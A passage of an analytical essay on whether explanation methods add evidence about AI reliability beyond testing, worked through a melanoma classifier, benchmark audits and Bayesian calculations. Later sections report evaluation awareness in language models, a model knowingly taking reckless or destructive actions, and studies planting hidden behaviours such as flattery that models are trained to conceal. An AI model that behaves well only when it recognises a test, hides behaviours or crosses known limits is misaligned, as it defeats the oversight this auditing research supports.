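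A prospective study is closer to ordinary practice because it tests a system on patients as they arrive instead of on old photographs. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, reviewed 11 such studies with more than 2,500 participants and found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well. They also found a high risk of bias in how the studies chose patients and ran the AI, and they describe validation as still at an early stage.

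Even a good prospective study may not show whether patients are better off when doctors use the system. To find out, researchers would ideally run a randomised trial in which some doctors use it and others don't. Grote and colleagues note that such trials raise more methodological problems for AI than for drugs. The results of a trial would also depend on what doctors do with the classifier's outputs, so it would measure something different from the classifier's reliability.

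### When the test itself is faulty

Ferrario and Loi's argument relies on established ways of validating reliability, but in 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in two of the best-known tests of how well language models write software. Neither test involves explanation methods.

The first, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that required a function name that the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark.

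OpenAI looked only at problems its model often failed, so this part of the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accept bad code. OpenAI also found another reason to think that scores were too high. All the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, presumably because they had been trained on them. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the correct solution from only a problem's identification number. This is another way a test can lose its independence from the data developers have used, and the developers may not know it has happened.

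OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes may mean very little.

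OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, but others have reached similar conclusions. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the first benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole second benchmark, which found 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

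These faults weaken the suggestion that sound tests are readily available, though they don't refute Ferrario and Loi, who require a sound test and not merely one without explanations. OpenAI had already paid three experts to review each problem in SWE-bench Verified when it created the benchmark in 2024. The melanoma test is simpler because a biopsy gives a much clearer standard than a set of software tests, but pathologists make mistakes too.

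### How much a clean record can show

Even a faultless test leaves some uncertainty, which is especially important when failures are supposed to be very rare. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes at all on n independent cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level, we set this probability equal to 0.05:

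(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim that the classifier fails no more than once in 10,000 cases, the office would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the office would then need about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim.

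The cases also have to be independent. If 1,000 clean photographs show only 200 patients, they provide less evidence than photographs of 1,000 different patients would. Suppose the classifier has a fault that affects every photograph from certain models of camera, and the 1,000 photographs come from 10 models. The office has then tested only 10 cases for this fault. If the fault appears in none of them, the office can conclude only that it affects no more than about 26 per cent of camera models, assuming the 10 are a random sample.

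For rare conditions, the number of cases needed quickly becomes impractical. To test the claim that the classifier misses no more than 1 melanoma in 10,000, the office would need all 30,000 cases to be melanomas. In a practice where 5 lesions in 100 are melanomas, it would have to collect about 600,000 lesions and establish the true diagnosis of each. If the company retrained the classifier in the meantime, the office would have to repeat the test on all 30,000 melanomas.

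## Whether an explanation adds evidence that tests cannot give

Even if the classifier found all 30,000 melanomas, the photographs would come from particular hospitals, cameras and years, and the doctor's next patient might differ from all of them. Two classifiers can get the same test score while responding to different features of the photographs, and they may disagree on new photographs where those features no longer occur together. If an explanation can show the doctor which of the two she has, it gives her a reason to trust or distrust it that the score does not. This is the most serious objection to Ferrario and Loi's claim that explanations are inessential.

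### Equal scores, different classifiers

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier could score equally well on some archive by using the ruler or the lesion. The training data then favour neither, so which classifier the company gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

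D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural fault, where getting the best score on the training data requires using the misleading feature. They mention a real skin classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the ink carried extra information, and any classifier trained to score well on those photographs would tend to use it. If a training procedure is merely underspecified, running it twice can produce one sound classifier and one faulty one.

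To look for the problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The copies' accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, two copies gave different labels to about 16 per cent of ordinary images and about 51 per cent of images in a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. Some of the extra disagreement is unsurprising because the copies labelled only about a quarter of those images correctly, and classifiers that make more mistakes have more opportunities to differ.

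The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy on different skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types the researchers analysed, and the evidence for the fourth was weak.

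Their clearest medical example is a set of models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The records include the time of each blood sample and the other tests staff ordered with it. Hospitals usually take routine samples in the morning, so a sample at another hour can be a sign that staff are already worried about the patient. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more from model to model. Two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, but mostly at different points in the records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test.

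D'Amour and colleagues found all these differences with tests, not with explanation methods, so their study directly supports more varied testing and only indirectly supports using explanations.

Later work has compared explanations as well. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, study the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. They trained sets of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. They then compared feature attributions for pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input, and found that networks with similar accuracy could get that answer from different features. They caution that attributions do not prove what happens inside a network. A difference between two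 attributions may therefore come from the networks or from the attribution method.

Underspecification will affect the skin classifier each time the company retrains it. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging systems whose accuracy varies by about 1 percentage point between training runs. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a method that led by 6 points had more than a 5 per cent chance of being the worse one. They took the variation from studies of a few hundred cases and expect it to be smaller in larger studies.

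The doctor can ignore this variation for the version that the testing office examined, because the test measured that particular version. But an update is a new model trained by the same procedure, and it may get the same score by using something else in the photographs. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) mentions a proposal to detect this by comparing the explanations of models produced by the same procedure. The variation can also be useful. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that developers who discover a fault in one model could switch to an equally accurate one without it, although they would still need a way to tell which models have the fault.

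### Which cases should count

Distribution shift occurs when a system is used on cases from a different source or period than its training data. Grote and colleagues distinguish several causes. Background conditions can change, as when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms became less useful for predicting infection. Using a model can also change the cases it receives. If nurses at the clinic started putting a ruler beside every lesion the classifier labeled cancerous, follow-up photographs would contain rulers because of the classifier's outputs.

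A reliability figure therefore applies to a particular class of cases, and it is often unclear which class the doctor should use. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 92 per cent of the 1,000 lesions in a test, but only 12 of the 20 that had a dressing at the edge of the photograph. If her next patient has a dressing, she could expect the classifier to be right 92 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, depending on the class she uses. The narrower class seems more relevant, but it contains very few cases. She could also keep narrowing it, for example to dressings on dark skin photographed with the clinic's new camera, until there were no cases left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also arises in practice. Of the roughly 4,000 photographs that D'Amour and colleagues used to compare skin types, only 109 showed the second darkest of the six types on the usual scale.

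According to Grote and colleagues, Buijsman has proposed that a process only needs to be reliable over a local range of cases similar to the one at hand, provided the range is wide enough that a correct output is not an accident. This is sensible, since it doesn't matter to the doctor how the classifier does on photographs that nobody at her clinic would take. But whether two cases are similar depends on what the classifier uses. Two photographs of the same mole, one with a ruler and one without, are practically the same case if the classifier uses the lesion, but very different cases if it uses the ruler. So the doctor can't tell which test cases resemble her patient's without some idea of what the classifier responds to, and an explanation is one way to get it.

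Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, goes further, arguing that a record of accurate outputs can never by itself justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable. Models with equally good records may behave differently in use, and in many domains unusual cases are individually rare but common taken together, so even a large test will leave out many of them. He adds that opacity makes it harder to discard the bad models. He still thinks scientists can justifiably rely on deep learning, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe.

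Duede's argument works well against a test on data from the same source as the training data. It is less convincing against a test on photographs from thirty clinics with different cameras and habits, though that test is also just a record of outputs. He does show that the doctor needs some reason other than the score to think the test covered the conditions under which the classifier might fail.

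### What a clean heat map adds

A simple calculation shows how an explanation could add to a test. Suppose a company's training procedure produces a classifier that uses either the lesion or the ruler, each with probability 0.5, and the ordinary test can't tell which. An explanation method flags the ruler in 80 per cent of classifiers that use it, and in 20 per cent of those that use the lesion. (Researchers would have to establish these rates on classifiers whose workings they already knew.) The company applies the method to its classifier and gets no flag. By Bayes' theorem,

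P(lesion | no flag) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The ordinary test score leaves the probability at 0.5, because both kinds of classifier would get the same score. The absence of a flag raises it to 0.8. If classifiers that use the lesion are more likely to be reliable at the clinic, the explanation is a direct reason to believe that this one is reliable there, even though nobody has debugged anything.

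Now suppose the testing office adds a test on photographs without rulers, and 95 per cent of the classifiers that rely on the lesion pass it, but only 5 per cent of those that rely on the ruler do. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 classifiers.

| | Use the lesion | Use the ruler | Share that use the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 400 | 100 | 80% |
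| Pass the ruler-free test | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Pass and not flagged | 380 | 5 | 98.7% |
| Pass but flagged | 95 | 20 | 82.6% |

If the doctor knows only that the classifier passed, she should think there is a 1 in 20 chance that it uses the ruler. If she also learns whether there was a flag, the chance falls to 1 in 77 if there was none and rises to about 1 in 6 if there was one. The heat maps therefore give her evidence that the test result does not, and she still has reason to ask about them after reading the test report. The test is much stronger evidence, since a pass multiplies the odds that the classifier uses the lesion by 19, while the absence of a flag multiplies them by only 4.

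The last two rows of the table assume that the flag and the test result are independent given what the classifier uses. Among classifiers that use the ruler, for example, those that pass must get flags as often as those that fail. This could easily be false, because a classifier that uses the ruler only slightly might both pass the test and produce a heat map in which the ruler hardly stands out. In the extreme case, the method would flag 80 per cent of the 500 ruler-reliant classifiers but none of the 25 that pass. Then 405 classifiers would pass without a flag, and 380 of them, or 93.8 per cent, would use the lesion. The figure for a pass alone is 95 per cent, so a clean heat map would make it slightly less likely that a classifier that passed uses the lesion.

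If the two are independent and the flag is at all informative, the flag adds no evidence after a pass only if no classifier that uses the ruler ever passes the test. If 1 in 1,000 of those classifiers passed, a pass would raise the probability that a classifier does not use the ruler to about 99.9 per cent, and the absence of a flag would hardly change it. Ferrario and Loi are nearly right about tests that good.

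Real explanations are also less clear-cut than a flag that is either present or absent. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the same output for the same input almost always has many possible explanations. If the company tries five methods and reports only the one that does not highlight the ruler, the 80 and 20 per cent no longer apply. It should decide which method to use and what counts as a flag before it looks at the results. Mattioli and colleagues also say that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify using an AI. Both claims are consistent with the calculation, because a clean heat map can be evidence without being proof or a requirement.

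Peters defends the idea that explanations can serve as reasons by comparing them with the reasons a neuroradiologist might give for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The neuroradiologist points out plaques on the patient's scan, describes her training, and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters thinks explanation methods can provide reasons of the same sort, and he counts accuracy as only one of several things that scientists need before they trust the developers of an opaque model. The comparison is helpful, but the plaques are mainly evidence about one patient. Likewise, a single heat map is better evidence about one output than about the system's reliability. To learn about reliability, the developers would have to examine many outputs, including ones where a fault would show.

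### Finding the missing test

Ferrario and Loi could reply that the heat map adds something only because the ruler-free test is imperfect, and that the office could improve the test, or run another, until the heat map added nothing. This seems right for rulers, because a good enough test could reveal everything the doctor needs to know about the classifier's use of them.

But the office has to know to remove the rulers. D'Amour and colleagues describe three sorts of stress test, which compare a model's scores across groups, try it on data from a different source, or change individual inputs to see whether the output changes. Someone has to choose the groups, the source or the change, and they say that covering the likely failures is a major challenge that requires knowledge of the subject. A model's results on a few such tests may be a poor guide to its results on the rest. Among copies of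 the same image classifier, scores on one kind of corrupted image did not reliably predict scores on another. If the office can list 30 things in the photographs that the classifier might use, it needs 30 tests to check them one at a time and another 435 to check them in pairs. An explanation method may highlight something that is not on the list.

A better reply doesn't need a list. If the office draws its photographs at random from the clinic's, they will include whatever the clinic's photographs include, in roughly the same proportions. A classifier that uses the ruler will do badly in that test if clinic staff rarely use rulers, even if nobody has thought about rulers. This would answer the objection for common features, as long as the clinic doesn't change much.

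Testing on a random sample is less effective for rare features, such as a misleading sticker. If 1 photograph in 500 contained one, a random sample of 1,000 would typically include only two. Two mistakes in 1,000 would not noticeably lower the score, and the office would have no reason to connect them. The office also cannot sample photographs from next year, when the clinic may have a new camera. But if an explanation shows that the classifier responds to the colour of the background, the doctor can foresee trouble with a camera that changes that colour.

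Explanations can miss things too, as when heat maps failed to reveal the blurred backgrounds. Even when an explanation is clear, Grote and colleagues note that, outside textbook cases, it is often hard to tell whether using a particular statistical relationship makes a model more or less robust.

Even so, the justification doesn't all come from tests. When a heat map reveals a ruler, it leads to a test, which can then justify the doctor's belief. But a thorough examination that reveals nothing suspicious leads to no further test. If she is then justified in being somewhat more confident that the classifier has no fault that the existing tests would miss, her justification comes from the examination. Some larger set of tests might have justified the same confidence, and in that sense the examination was inessential, but that is little help to her if nobody can say which tests those are.

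### The little-tested model and the widely tested one

The numbers above support Ferrario and Loi's view that a little-tested explainable model deserves no more confidence than an opaque one that has succeeded in "many more and more diverse cases". The probability that a classifier uses the lesion is 0.8 if the only evidence is a clean heat map, and 0.95 if the only evidence is that it passed the ruler-free test.

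However, their comparison changes both the explanations and the amount of testing. To find out whether explanations add anything, we should keep the testing the same. If a hospital can choose between two classifiers that have both passed the ruler-free test, and only one has also been examined without raising a flag, the figure is 0.987 for that one and 0.95 for the other. Other things being equal, the hospital should prefer the one with the clean examination.

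Ferrario and Loi's verdict also depends on the extra cases being diverse in ways that affect the classifier's output. Suppose the opaque classifier has succeeded on 20,000 photographs from thirty hospitals, but dermatologists at all thirty put rulers beside the lesions that worry them. Even if the photographs covered many ages, skin types and cameras, the probability that the classifier uses the lesion would stay at 0.5, because a ruler detector would have succeeded too. For a classifier tested on 200 of the same photographs, with no flag, the probability would be 0.8. Its accuracy would be less certain, since 200 photographs are few, but a doctor in a practice without rulers could reasonably prefer it.

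### Systems that may recognise a test

Testing more cases also does not help if a system behaves differently in tests than in use. The skin classifier cannot do this deliberately, but developers of language models now look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. They call this evaluation awareness, a term that need not imply consciousness. If one model behaved well everywhere and another behaved well only when its situation looked like a test, both would pass every test that the second model could recognise. Passing such tests, whether once or 10,000 times, would multiply the odds in favour of the sound model by 1, leaving them unchanged.

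Developers publish system cards with their models to describe the tests they ran and the results. The AI company Anthropic has used these cards to report evidence from inside its models as well as from their behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on such "white-box" investigations. Researchers probed the model for internal representations of evaluation awareness. They also inhibited those representations and examined the effects in scenarios where the model could misbehave.

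In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described several methods of internal analysis as practical tools for assessing the model. They included sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret, and attribution graphs, which trace how these patterns contribute to an output. Anthropic also estimated how often the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer considers this shift to internal evidence perhaps the most innovative part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that the company no longer relies on whether the model says it is being tested.

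There is some reason to think that an explanation can add evidence that tests cannot give. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness but does not always express it, so reading what the model writes would miss some of it. The company also says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analysis indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. A record of the actions would show the damage but might not show whether the model had misread its instructions or had registered the limit and crossed it anyway. The difference matters for predicting the model's later behavior, since clearer instructions might prevent the first kind of failure but not the second.

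This evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and outsiders have questioned parts of it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports improvement on most measures of alignment, meaning roughly how far the model behaves as its developers intend, along with "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates this awareness. It also objects that the evaluators were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. As with the flag and the test, two pieces of evidence add less if the same fault can mislead both. The post claims only that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

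Inhibiting a representation and watching what the model does is still a test of behaviour, as Ferrario and Loi might say, but the result means little unless the researchers have found the right representation, which requires internal analysis. The test therefore fails to meet premise 5 of the argument, which requires it to be sound on grounds independent of the explanations. If developers have no better test, then either nobody is justified in believing that such a model has become more reliable, or premise 5 is too strict. Even without a better test, the model's record in ordinary use could supply independent evidence, but developers can collect that record only after people have started to rely on the model.

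## Checking whether the explanation method can be relied on

The calculation about clean heat maps assumed that the method flags 80 per cent of the classifiers that use the ruler and 20 per cent of those that use the lesion. If it flagged 60 per cent of both, a clean heat map would leave the probability that a classifier uses the lesion at 0.5, however convincing the map looked. So before the doctor can treat a heat map as evidence, somebody has to find out how often the method is wrong.

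### Randomising the model

If a method's heat maps don't depend on what a model has learned, it will flag both kinds of classifier equally often. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this that takes little computation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their heat maps barely changed. These heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Guided backpropagation's heat maps also barely changed in the 2020 debugging study.

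In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's result depends on the images. When a picture contains one prominent object, a map of what the network uses may look much like a map of outlines. Guided backpropagation passed when the test used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The company should therefore run the test on photographs that contain both a lesion and a ruler.

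More recent work has applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to look for patterns inside its models. Researchers often score such patterns by having a language model describe each one and checking how well the description predicts where the pattern appears. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores for trained language models with those for copies whose weights were random. The scores were similar in many settings. The patterns in the random copies tended to appear on only one word or a few, so a description could be accurate without reflecting anything the model had learned.

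In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the patterns, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four mostly found the patterns that occurred most often, so they could miss a rare fault. On a real language model, autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

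A method that passes a randomisation test responds to the model's weights in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong things. The test can therefore be used to rule a method out, but not to obtain the 80 and 20 per cent figures.

### Altering features and planting faults

Developers can paint out the ruler to confirm a suspected fault, and this also tests the heat map that highlighted the ruler. If the classification doesn't change, the heat map may still be right, because the classifier could be responding to either a ruler or a dark lesion. It would then still classify a dark lesion as cancerous after the ruler is removed.

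*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied this kind of check to features from a sparse autoencoder, using 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. The test scored methods on how well they ranked the edited features above others, with 0.5 meaning chance. The best score was 0.792 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.520 when it removed something. The edits were an imperfect standard, because the model's readout moved in the expected direction in only 77 per cent of the removals and 70 per cent of the insertions. Still, the gap suggests a method may need separate error rates for different kinds of change.

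To measure hits and false alarms, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For text, the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes inserting words that give away the label, confirming that the trained model uses them, and checking whether the explanation ranks those words near the top. Asking people which words matter cannot replace this test, because the model may use different words.

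*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports the kind of rates the doctor needs, for classifiers that use both images and text. With a strict threshold, its method flagged every prediction that relied on a planted image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of those that relied on a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it flagged 81.0 per cent of the predictions that relied on a text shortcut, but had false alarm rates of 4.4 and 6.7 per cent on two datasets. If a prediction has a 0.5 probability of not relying on a text shortcut, that probability rises to 0.79 when the method doesn't flag it with the strict threshold, and to about 0.83 with the looser one.

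These rates are close to those in the ruler example, but they apply to single predictions, not whole classifiers. The method also flags predictions that depart from the model's usual balance between image and text. If most of the reference cases contained the shortcut, as most of the archive's cancer photographs contained a ruler, relying on it would be part of that usual balance, and the method might flag nothing.

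An explanation method's hit rate on faulty models means little without its false alarm rate on sound ones. In their 2022 study of planted hospital tags, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heat map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, both for faulty models, which relied on the tag, and for sound models, which did not. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
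|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, faulty model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, sound model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog photographs, faulty model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog photographs, sound model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the first three methods highlighted the tag about as much when it did not affect the model's output as when the model relied on it. Anyone who looked only at the faulty model would have thought the methods worked well. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation separated faulty from sound models about as well as integrated gradients did, even though it had failed the 2018 randomisation test. This supports the reply that the test's result depends on the images.

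The scores measure similarity, so they don't show what share of models a developer would flag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the tag study's pessimistic conclusion. It reports that explanations contain a significant amount of information about such faults even when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Both could be right, since a statistical procedure may detect a difference between heat maps that a person overlooks. The company therefore has to measure error rates for the method together with the person or program that reads its output.

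In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many openings for the investigated model to complete. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall, though they helped with some behaviours.

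When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the agent's success fell to 22.3 per cent, partly because models often confessed to faults they did not have. What a model writes about itself can therefore be wrong whether it admits a fault or denies one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

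### What agreement between methods shows

Researchers usually don't know what a model really uses, so they often compare explanation methods with one another. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria for doing this properly.

One criterion, robustness, applies to each method separately. A method is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge define robustness for local explanations in terms of distance. If two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, are closer than some tolerance, their explanations must also be close, and if the cases are far enough apart, their explanations must be far apart too. They allow exceptions to the second requirement, since the same explanation is sometimes right for different cases. They count the failures in the 2018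 randomisation test as violations of this requirement, because a trained network and a random one are very different models.

The other criterion compares methods that share the same goal and have already met the first criterion. An explanation is robust if the methods agree about the same case and give different explanations for different cases. Without the second requirement, methods that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would pass because they always agree.

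Schuster and Boge treat both criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation, which seems too strict. Two photographs of the same dark lesion might be nearly identical except that the first includes a ruler. A classifier might label the first cancerous because of the ruler and the second because of the lesion. The inputs are similar and the outputs are the same, but a correct method would give very different explanations. Adjusting the tolerances to allow for this would require already knowing that the ruler affects the classifier's output.

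The criteria are also not sufficient, as Schuster and Boge recognise. They say that earlier studies show only that failing the criteria damages trust, and that researchers still have to find out how strongly meeting them correlates with being correct. They propose using benchmarks where the correct explanation is known, as it is when faults are planted.

Agreement is most informative when methods make different mistakes. Schuster and Boge cite the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Suppose two methods each have the 80 and 20 per cent rates and neither flags the ruler. If their errors are independent, the probability that the classifier uses the lesion is

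0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If the second method always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.8. Guided GradCAM, for example, multiplies GradCAM's map by guided backpropagation's map, so its agreement with guided backpropagation is hardly independent confirmation. In the October 2026 study of edited features, global SHAP and integrated gradients also got identical scores, which were close to chance for removed features.

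Two heat maps can differ without either being wrong because, as Mattioli and colleagues point out, explanation methods make different assumptions about what an explanation is. Gradients measure the effect of small changes to a photograph, while integrated gradients explain an output relative to a reference image. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing or validating methods across such differences may be difficult or even meaningless. That goes too far for the doctor's purposes, because researchers can still measure how well each method separates classifiers that use the ruler from those that use the lesion.

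### The regress argument

A defender of Ferrario and Loi could draw a new argument from the regress that worries reliabilists. If the regress ends only with tests that are sound on independent grounds, those tests seem to provide all the justification.

The same reasoning would apply to a thermometer. A laboratory checks one in baths of known temperature, and a nurse then uses it to measure a patient's temperature at 39.5 degrees. Without that check, she wouldn't be justified in believing that he has a fever. But the check involved no information about the patient, and its results were the same before she took the reading. If the check alone justified her belief, she could have diagnosed the fever without using the thermometer.

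Similarly, tests on known classifiers can establish the 80 and 20 per cent figures, but they leave the probability that the company's own classifier uses the lesion at 0.5. Only examining that classifier can change the probability, to 0.8 if the method raises no flag or to 0.2 if it raises one. The regress argument would also wrongly imply that testing the 200 melanomas added nothing, because the testing office's figures depend on biopsies, and somebody had to establish that pathologists read biopsies well.

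Only a weaker form of premise 5 holds. Independent verification is still needed, but it can be used to check the explanation method instead of measuring each reliability gain directly. If the method is accurate enough, it could then justify some belief in a gain that nobody had measured directly, though few of the methods above come close to that accuracy.

A better objection to the comparison is that nobody has a theory of heat maps comparable to the physics of thermometers. Physics gives us reason to expect a thermometer to behave the same way for the laboratory and the nurse, who measure the same quantity. Heat maps' success with tags and stripes, by contrast, was a poor guide to how well they would work with blurred backgrounds.

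Some experiments come closer to measuring how an explanation method responds to different degrees of a fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes networks trained to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog photographs. The share of dog photographs with the patch varied from 0 to 100 per cent, over 17 values. As it rose, more of the pixels that the method highlighted most strongly fell inside the patch. This is a better test than comparing only a sound model with a thoroughly faulty one. But the experiment varied how common the patch was in training, which may not be proportional to how much the network uses it.

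Ferrario and Loi could also reply that if the office can build classifiers known to use rulers, it can test for rulers directly and ignore the heat maps. That is good advice for rulers, but the office can't test directly for faults nobody has thought of. It can rely on the heat maps to reveal those only if the method's error rates on the faults researchers planted also apply to them.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

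There is good evidence that some planted faults are too easy to find. Researchers often plant a behaviour in a language model by training it further on little except examples of that behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with the originals. Even on the first few words of unrelated text, the differences in internal activity revealed what the extra training had been about. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of this trace.

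In AuditBench, the agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group better represents future models.

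Some models in these comparisons may have been harder simply because they showed the behaviour less often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this using 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of the explanation methods still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks mixed into a model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how natural faults arise, were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Quirks learned by imitating another model's outputs were generally harder still.

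*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural such models are. One measure tests whether a judge can tell a model's written reasoning from the original model's. If the model were perfectly natural, the judge would be right only 50 per cent of the time. Another tests whether differences in internal activity between the two models reveal the planted behaviour. These measures should weed out the least natural models. However, the second measure itself uses an explanation method. Researchers who select models that pass it may end up with faults that this method and similar ones are unusually bad at finding, so a benchmark built from those models could underestimate the method.

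The ruler case has a simpler version of the problem. The faulty models in the hospital-tag study relied heavily on the tag, but a real classifier might rely much less on rulers and still make serious mistakes. Suppose the method flags 80 per cent of classifiers that depend heavily on rulers but only 40 per cent of those that depend on them moderately. If "lesion" and moderate dependence were equally likely beforehand, the absence of a flag raises the probability of "lesion" only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. The company should therefore plant weak faults as well as strong ones and report the detection rate for each.

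### Using one method to repair and to certify

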